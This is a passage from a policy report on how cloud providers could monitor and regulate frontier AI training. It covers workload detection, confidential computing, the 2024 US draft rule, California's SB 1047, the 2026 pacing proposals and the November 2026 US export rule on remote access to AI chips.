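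Hiding a training run also takes extra time or compute. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, only one of eight disguises defeated the detector, and a full day of monitoring still exposed at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small training experiments, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. Such a burden would probably deter a company trying to avoid paperwork, but it might not deter a government-backed project that had no other way to get the chips.

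The choice of sensor depends on whom the regulator trusts. A provider that runs the basic software on its machines can read the chips' built-in measurements itself, without relying on the customer. But whoever controls the machines could falsify those readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware if the regulator doubts the provider or the developer owns the data centre. The other two teams' power sensors avoid this problem, but an inspector would have to install them and protect them from interference.

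### Where the categories blur

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again. The attempts are inference, although their purpose is to train the model.

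Generating answers, a form of inference, can take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Generating answers took 49 per cent of the average step, and 58 per cent when the answers included longer reasoning. A developer may also run training and inference on separate machines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with separate groups of chips for each, together with several clusters on which the model could carry out tasks. A provider that hosted only the inference machines would see what looked like ordinary inference.

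A provider could therefore undercount a training run by a wide margin. Suppose the customer in the example of 3,200 chips at 40 per cent utilisation is doing reinforcement learning, and half the operations go into generating answers. A provider that counted only the work that looked like training would report about 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the EU threshold, even though the run had reached the threshold. If the provider also counted all inference, it might include answers to paying users, which are not part of the run.

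The 2026 experiments leave this problem largely unexamined. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the ordinary training jobs they recorded, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated conventional training with a steady rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may become an unreliable basis for regulation, because developers can increasingly improve a model's results through fine-tuning or by using more compute when they run it. Compute accounting is less vulnerable than classification because, whatever the customer was doing, its total compute is still an upper limit on the amount that went into any one model. To find out the actual amount, the provider would need the customer to report it.

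The full size of a training run is also harder to establish when the run is spread across several sites. A single provider can combine the records of its own data centres fairly easily, and traffic between the centres may show that they are working on the same job. When a developer uses several providers, each sees only its own part of the run, so they would have to share records to work out the total. Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much, since an unusually high rate can reveal a large project even if the customer uses a provider only briefly.

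Regulators may also lack authority over the provider that holds the records. Erben and colleagues note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation or the power to enforce its law abroad. As a voluntary alternative, they suggest that developers ask their cloud providers for usage data to support their own reports. This would help honest developers prove their figures, but a developer that wanted to conceal its usage would have no reason to request the data.

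### What a provider cannot see, and confidential computing

Billing, traffic and power records contain almost nothing about the substance of a customer's work. A provider cannot use them to identify the training data, confirm that the developer ran a particular safety test or learn the result. The records also do not show what the model can do, because two developers may use the same amount of compute and produce models with very different abilities. The Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but a provider's usage records would not help identify such a model.

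The provider usually doesn't know which model a customer is running. It can close the customer's whole account, but as of 2024 Heim and colleagues found no way for it to block just one dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data. They regard routine access to customers' code and data as unacceptable, and providers' contracts generally forbid it.

Confidential computing might allow a customer to prove specific facts without giving the provider this access. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps the code and data inside it hidden even from the owner of the machine. A check might work as follows:

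1. The customer and the regulator agree on a program that, for example, runs a safety test on a model.
2. The customer loads the program and its model into the protected environment.
3. The processor produces a signed statement identifying the program that ran, using a secret key built into the hardware.
4. The provider or regulator checks the signature and receives the test result, but never sees the model.

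The same approach could show that a developer did or did not train on a particular dataset. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that reports backed by hardware would give regulators more confidence that measurements came from the chips they meant to monitor. But the signature proves only that a certain program ran on certain inputs. Someone must still determine whether the test was good and whether the tested model is the one the developer offers to the public.

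Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre processors from Intel and AMD have trusted execution environments, which large cloud companies already offer to customers, mainly to protect sensitive data. Using them to verify AI development is much less mature. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on checking training than on testing finished models. One method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the inspector.

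Proving that a developer did not train a large model is harder still, because a record of permitted work does not cover other machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that developers produce a verified receipt for every job in their data centres. If the receipts account for the chips' full capacity and none is for a forbidden run, those chips had no computing time left for one. This would require special hardware in every chip concerned and a reliable list of all the developer's data centres. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the broader hardware design behind the proposal as still at an early stage.

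## The 2024 federal draft rule and California's SB 1047

Two measures put forward in 2024 would have given cloud providers in the United States a legal role in overseeing AI training, but neither came into force. In January the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models. In August California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the operators of very large computing clusters to check their customers and be able to shut down the computing those customers used.

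### The orders behind the federal draft

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, the day before leaving office. The order targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers to steal data or spy, then moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. It also authorised "special measures", which would let the department restrict or forbid accounts for a particular foreign customer or a whole country's customers if it found a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

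Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, cloud providers would have to report foreign customers that used their services to train a large AI model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The order also called for identity checks by foreign resellers, companies abroad that rent American cloud services and rent them out again.

The department combined the two orders in one draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft applied to any American company that offered IaaS, including resellers. Its definition of IaaS covered free trials, proxy servers and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. Many of the companies with new duties would therefore have had nothing to do with frontier AI.

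### Identifying customers and supervising resellers

Each provider would have written its own customer identification programme, suited to its size and risks, with these minimum steps:

1. Collect every new customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses it uses to reach the account.
2. Work out whether the customer or any of its beneficial owners is foreign.
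3. Verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners.
4. Certify the programme to the Commerce Department every year.

American customers would have given the same basic details, but providers would have had to verify them only if a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold some of the service to a foreigner. American frontier developers would therefore have faced almost no scrutiny. The draft also asked for less information than Egan and Heim had proposed a few months earlier. It left out official identity numbers, which the department considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verification.

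In its annual certificate, a provider would have had to state how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify and when it would close each one. It would also have had to describe its tools for detecting large training runs, so a provider without any would have had to disclose that. The department could have demanded the provider's written programme within ten days, inspected it and requested an audit.

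A provider could avoid the identity checks if the Commerce Secretary approved its programme for preventing abuse. In deciding, the Secretary would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and whether it had joined an industry group that aimed to detect abuse without exposing customers' data. The exemption did not cover the report on AI training.

The draft used infrastructure contracts most directly as a tool of regulation in its rules for foreign resellers, which relied on the American provider's commercial power. The provider had to make each reseller run its own identification programme and certify that programme every year. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. The US government might have had no practical way to punish a small cloud company in Asia, but the American supplier could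 stop serving it.

The draft did not count an American provider's foreign subsidiaries as American providers. A foreign customer might therefore have avoided the checks by renting from a subsidiary, unless the subsidiary qualified as a reseller. Commenters had argued that including subsidiaries would exceed the 2021 order.

### Reporting foreign training runs

A provider would have had to report a transaction once it had "knowledge" that the deal could allow a foreign customer to train a model of the kind described in the 2023 executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition of knowledge from export-control law. The definition included having reason to know and being aware of a high probability, and officials could infer knowledge from a provider's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a foreign AI company requested tens of thousands of chips, the provider would have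 had difficulty claiming ignorance on the grounds that it never asked what they were for.

The draft rule's definition covered models that met certain technical conditions and could aid or automate parts of a cyberattack, such as finding software vulnerabilities or selecting targets. Providers could not have judged such abilities from their own records, so the department proposed that the Commerce Secretary publish binding technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold. Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model. That would have produced reports on many harmless projects, but providers could at least have followed a rule that depended on size.

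At a minimum, the report had to identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. It was not a request for permission. After a compliance check, officials could recommend measures to reduce the risk that a provider's machines would be used for such training, or review the transaction under the department's separate powers over technology deals with foreign parties. Officials could use the special measures to cut off a customer only for malicious cyber activity, so training a large model would not have been enough.

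### Industry objections and the fate of the draft

The department had already consulted the public on the identity checks in September 2021, two years before the AI order, and received 21 comments. Many commenters supported record keeping, and most agreed that the department should weigh costs against benefits. Their main objections were about cost and effectiveness:

- Compliance would be expensive. Providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, and had no common standard for collecting anything more.
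- Skilled hackers would get past identity checks, so the burden would fall mostly on honest customers.
- The special measures might drive foreign customers to cloud companies based in other countries.
- Collecting more personal data might conflict with European or Californian privacy law, or disrupt negotiations over data transfers.

The 2024 draft partly met these objections by letting providers design their own programmes and apply for exemptions. It could do little about determined evasion. A hacker needs only a few servers, which are easy to rent with a stolen identity. A customer that wants 50,000 chips cannot stay as anonymous. Identity checks are therefore probably more useful for overseeing frontier training than for stopping the hacking that prompted the 2021 order.

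President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the stated legal basis for the training report and for the detailed duties for foreign resellers. Order 13984, which authorizes identity checks, records and special measures, remained in force. The department could probably still require some checks on resellers' customers, because the 2021 order also covers foreigners who sublet American cloud services. But officials could use these powers only to learn who a foreign customer was, not whether the customer was training a large model.

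Comments on the draft closed on 29 April 2024. Nie found that two years later, providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers. The government acted on rented AI chips in November 2026, but used export licences instead.

### SB 1047's duties on cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, is best known for rules that would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut down their models. A shorter part of the bill dealt with "a person that operates a computing cluster" and, unlike the federal draft, covered both American and foreign customers.

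A cluster came under the bill if it could be used to train AI, its machines were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and its theoretical maximum speed was at least 10²⁰ operations per second. For Nvidia's H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the threshold corresponds to

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

The bill did not specify the numerical precision at which to measure computing capacity. An H100 is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so 50,000 of them would have met the threshold at 8-bit precision. An operator with 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that it was either above or below the threshold. OpenAI's Abilene site, measured at 8-bit precision, is about twenty times over the threshold.

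The operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Lower limits applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data). From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations.

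The bill's thresholds for clusters and models did not fit together well. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster of 25,000 would reach the same total in 116 days, but would fall below the cluster threshold even when measured with 8-bit numbers. The developer would have had to follow the bill's safety rules, but the owner of the smaller cluster would not have had to check the developer's identity. A developer willing to wait could have chosen such a cluster to avoid attention.

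The cost condition would have created another gap over time. Training with 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of peak speed takes about 69 million H100-hours, which costs more than $100 million only if an hour costs more than about $1.44. As the price of computation fell, the bill would have stopped covering models trained with that many operations, and operators would no longer have had to check the customers training them.

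When the duties did apply, an operator needed written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer managed its machines, with the date and time of each access;
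- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to California's Attorney General on request;
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

Providers were capable of most of this. They had to judge the customer's intention, which they could do by asking and comparing the answer with the size of the order. They did not have to read code, measure the model's abilities or report the customer to anyone unless asked.

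The shutdown duty was broader than the other duties because it also covered models that the customer was running but not training. The bill required operators only to have the ability to shut down, and did not say when they should use it, who could order a shutdown or whether a contract could limit it. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction over violations of the bill, and an order that expressly required CoreWeave to stop serving OpenAI would have satisfied the suspension clause in their agreement. Without such an order, CoreWeave would have been able to shut down an unsafe training run but would have had no contractual right to do so.

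The digital-rights group EFF (2024) objected to this vagueness in a letter about an earlier version of the bill. It warned that unclear powers to demand customer records or a shutdown could allow "troublesome government control" over models. The bill that passed named only the Attorney General as entitled to the records, and let operators ask companies for corporate contact details instead of information about individual employees. It did not specify who could order a shutdown. It required developers, but not operators, to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure, although operators would know less than developers about who depended on the model.

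The fines for operators were also small, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI, at about $22.4 billion, are worth more than 2,000 times that limit. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, which would have been over $10 million for a model that cost more than $100 million to train. The Attorney General could also seek damages, so an operator's total liability might have been larger, but the fines alone would not have persuaded an operator to risk losing a major customer.

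### The veto and the state laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He was criticising the regulation of AI by model size and did not single out the duties on cluster operators. His criticisms still matter for providers, because size is one of the few things about a model that a provider can estimate. A law that regulated AI by use, as Newsom preferred, would give providers much less to do.

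California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York adopted the RAISE Act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, notes that the two states already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe the risks of their models. Both laws regulate developers, and neither includes the customer checks or shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required of cluster operators. SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, so the state may become a compute provider.

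### Proposals to regulate frontier training in 2026

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were asking for stronger powers than SB 1047 had contained. In June, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to control the overall pace of development.

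Under this plan, the government could block a company from releasing a model, training it or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland (2026) supports the power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

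Amodei's outline places its safety duties on the companies that build AI, which makes it closer to SB 53 than to SB 1047. This choice is sensible because evaluators with roughly the same access as employees could read test results, inspect a model and question the people who trained it. A cloud provider can do none of this. It also cannot judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the blocking power Amodei proposes depends on that judgment.

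If a developer ignored an order blocking training, the government could still require the developer's cloud provider to cut off the machines, but only if the law gave officials authority over providers as well as developers. CoreWeave, for example, may suspend OpenAI if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a binding demand. An order addressed only to OpenAI would not clearly meet that condition, although CoreWeave might argue that the order was a government restriction beyond its control.

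Whether the government orders the cloud provider or the developer to stop also affects who pays. If a court ordered CoreWeave to suspend service, OpenAI would generally not owe the fees. But if the government ordered only OpenAI to stop training, CoreWeave's machines would remain available and OpenAI would presumably have to keep paying for them. OpenAI could use the chips for other work, such as answering users' questions, but it would have a strong financial reason to contest the order.

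Cloud providers could also look for undeclared training runs. A provider might notice an unfamiliar customer using enough compute to train a frontier model, whereas embedded evaluators see only the companies that let them in. SB 1047's customer assessment was meant to identify such customers, and a similar assessment would strengthen Amodei's plan.

They would be much less useful for enforcing the speed limit. Amodei suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Much of that work would be inference, such as running the model to write code or plan experiments, and to a provider it could look the same as serving customers. Yet the waiting period may be one of the more effective parts of the plan. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, while Anthropic's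 decision to postpone a large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Providers could easily see from their usage records that a training run had been postponed, but they would have trouble confirming that a company had respected the waiting period.

Other proposals would limit compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends rules on how AI companies allocate their compute, partly because rules that depend on subjective assessments of risk are more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A cloud provider's records could confirm how much compute a company had used in total, but not how the company divided it between research and serving customers. The think tank IFP would instead define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere once they pass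 a threshold. A provider could not tell from outside when a company had passed it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It leaves the method open and does not mention monitoring by cloud providers, though this could be one such tool.

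Provider duties could also return through the states. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. California could then require customer checks and shutdown capabilities even if Congress regulated only developers. Anthropic's June proposals would have limited states more by letting federal law override state law on the specific safety functions it covered. Under that approach, a court might have to decide whether a state's rules for cloud providers overlapped with federal rules for their customers.

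## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required an export licence for advanced AI chips going to any data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule controls cloud providers through the chips they need to buy, whereas the 2024 draft on customer identification would have made them report training runs.

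### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

Export law mainly covers things that cross a border, such as hardware shipments or software that someone abroad can download. When a Chinese company logs in to a chip in Malaysia, only instructions and results cross the border. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

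Because of these opinions, the export restrictions of October 2022 did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. In November 2023 BIS extended the restriction on buying to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but it could still rent them from a data centre there. INF Tech's deal in Indonesia and Tencent's in Japan relied on this difference between buying and renting.

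### Rules and guidance before November 2026

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have introduced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different conditions for different groups of countries, and controls on the weights of some advanced models. It would have affected cloud companies almost everywhere, because a foreign data centre would have needed a licence or an exemption to get chips, whoever its customers were.

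Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not formally withdraw the old rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime it was unclear which parts remained valid, since some restated earlier BIS guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used a licence to control remote access in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began to review applications to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. They also require the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties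 from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s would therefore have to check its own customers, although BIS had no general power over its cloud business. The condition may have had little practical effect, since *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had created an opening for sales to these subsidiaries, and that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the following year. The guidance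 did not require data centres to stop using the chips or suppliers to stop servicing them. It covered only companies that acquired chips, so a Chinese company could still avoid the requirement by renting them.

### Who needs a licence

The November rule adds a section, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, to the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Following an executive order, the rule calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".

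The duty to get a licence falls on whoever exports the chips, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. This could be Nvidia, a server manufacturer, a distributor or a cloud company equipping its own foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when all of these conditions hold:

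1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer containing such chips, or related software or technology.
2. It will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company covered by the rule.
3. That company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, and counts Hong Kong as part of China.
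4. The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The word "indirectly" prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the rule by renting through a reseller. The condition on the parent company extends the rule to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Singapore or London.

As in the 2024 draft, knowledge includes having reason to know. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. A chip manufacturer cannot see who rents machines in another company's data centre, so it will probably ask the data centre for written assurances. The data centre will then need similar assurances from its customers. An export rule can therefore produce customer checks much like those Egan and Heim proposed in 2023,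 but only for ownership and only along the supply chain for controlled chips.

The rule can apply to these transactions even when the chips never enter the United States. It keeps the worldwide scope of an earlier provision that applies US controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology. It also closes a common exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign server if it knows the server will be used for a prohibited purpose.

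### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). For AI chips,

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold in H100s is then

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

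The newer B200 is more than twice as powerful, so fewer are needed:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold | Servers with eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | 42 |

These figures leave out the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zero, because TPP does not count those speeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because the two chips differ mainly in memory.

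Total processing performance (TPP) avoids SB 1047's ambiguity about numerical precision. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each operation uses half as many bits, so its TPP stays the same. The data centre can also count the chips a customer has access to instead of estimating utilisation.

The threshold is low compared with the size of a frontier cluster. SB 1047 would have covered clusters of about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, more than 130 times as many. At the same precision and 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A company could not train a leading model on that many chips in a reasonable time, but it could train smaller models, improve existing ones or run a finished model for many users. BIS says it wants to control compute for both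 training and running advanced models.

The deals that Tan described are well above the threshold. Even if the chips were no faster than H100s, INF Tech's 2,300 would be about three times the threshold and Tencent's 15,000 almost twenty times. If Chinese companies are still using those machines, the operators now need licences to continue.

The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, so an operator cannot always get below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Suppose an operator provides a Chinese company with 500 H100s at each of two sites. Each site has about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked the total is 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that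 serve such customers from the rest. They also say the threshold and the method of adding up capacity are important subjects for comments to BIS, which will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Splitting the work would make a large training run slower and harder, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Splitting would matter much less for inference, where each site can answer requests on its own. Tencent would need about 20 operators to replace its 15,000 chips, again assuming those chips were no faster than H100s.

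### Existing services and later changes

The rule also covers a data centre that buys chips for permitted customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. If access then exceeds the threshold, the data centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres therefore have to keep checking their customers, because a takeover could turn a permitted customer into a restricted one even if the customer's work stays the same.

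Data centres that were already providing significant compute to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS is therefore relying heavily on operators' need for more chips. The existing machines have already arrived, and their use may not have changed, so there may be no new shipment or transfer for BIS to license. An operator that never intended to buy another American chip would have less reason to comply. Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so operators may dispute their obligations for services that began before November.

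The deadline could also cause conflicts with customers. A data centre operator that is refused a licence may have to end a multi-year contract early. If the contract resembles CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, the operator could invoke a clause allowing suspension because of government restrictions. Without such a clause, it might owe damages for obeying American law. New contracts will probably require customers to disclose their ownership, report changes and accept suspension if a licence is refused.

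### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user. BIS considers these systems much less of a threat to national security. The exception protects a large and mostly harmless business for foreign data centres, but it makes the rule harder to enforce because the need for a licence now depends on what the chips are used for.

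A company can run recommendations and train language models on the same kinds of chip, as ByteDance does. A data centre operator can easily establish where ByteDance has its headquarters and how many chips it rents, but power and traffic readings are a much less reliable guide to which sort of model a customer is training. The published experiments in workload classification mainly distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work. The operator will probably have to rely on the customer's description, unless the customer agrees to closer inspection.

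### Five countries with added restrictions

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. BIS thinks these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert the chips, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Amazon could therefore equip its own data centre in Singapore without this licence, but it would still need one under § 744.24 if it knew that a Chinese company would rent chips above the threshold there.

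This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. It may also help enforcement, since the US government can investigate and punish an American company more easily than an independent operator in Malaysia. If a government tolerates evasion, BIS says it may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. It may also add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

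Nvidia has begun using its position as a supplier in a similar way. Faisal reports that it will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can track the chips for US government audits. The software could help officials find a missing chip or confirm how many chips a site contains. It would not by itself identify the company renting the chips, and § 744.24 depends on that company's identity.

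### Data centres inside the United States

The rule almost certainly does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. It refers to data centres "wherever located", but requires a licence only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. Selling an Nvidia chip to an operator in Texas is not an export, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. Neither the domestic sale nor the rental would therefore require a licence under § 744.24.

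Other parts of the rule support this reading. BIS describes the rule's subject as computing power in "foreign data centers", and its press release refers to arrangements in third countries. Wiley concludes that the rule significantly narrows BIS's earlier position on remote computing but does not entirely reverse it. Other export restrictions may still apply to particular customers or uses.

American data centres are thus now less restricted in some ways than foreign ones. A Chinese company that now needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could try to rent them in Virginia instead. The risk of American surveillance that Tan described may deter it, but the November rule places no general duty on American cloud providers to verify customers who rent chips inside the United States.

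### Bills on remote access in Congress

Congress has considered giving BIS direct authority over the renting of AI chips. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of the internet or cloud services to access items covered by the export rules.

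This would add two powers that the November rule lacks. Items inside the United States are already subject to export regulations, so BIS could control a foreign customer's use of chips in an American data centre. BIS could also require a licence for the rental itself, even if no one ships or transfers a chip. An operator that already had all the machines it needed could then break the law by continuing to serve a customer without a licence, and would face more than the loss of future supplies.

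The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS make rules, but any new licence requirement would depend on the details BIS chose. Cloud companies would probably have to investigate foreign customers and document transactions in more detail, as Wise (2026) advises them to expect in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*. The authority would still cover only foreign persons, so BIS could not use it to stop an American developer's training run in the United States.

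By December 2026 the most likely route for new controls was the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures on chip exports to it, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, announced his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The measures are:

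- The AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

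Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also contains language, backed by McCormick, against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. If the final wording covers only overseas sites, it would give the November policy a firmer legal basis but would not close the gap for American data centres. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that the negotiated text included all three acts. Both chambers still had to vote on it.

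Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller proposal, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's argument that the bill would give companies the "legal clarity" to report. The 2024 draft would have made some reports compulsory.

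Voluntary reporting could help a provider that wants to cooperate but fears legal consequences. Its effect would depend on whether the act also protected the provider from claims under its contract. CoreWeave, for example, may examine OpenAI's data only if the law compels it to, and a law that merely permits reporting would not meet that condition. A provider would also have little commercial reason to report a large customer.

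### Arguments for and against the rule

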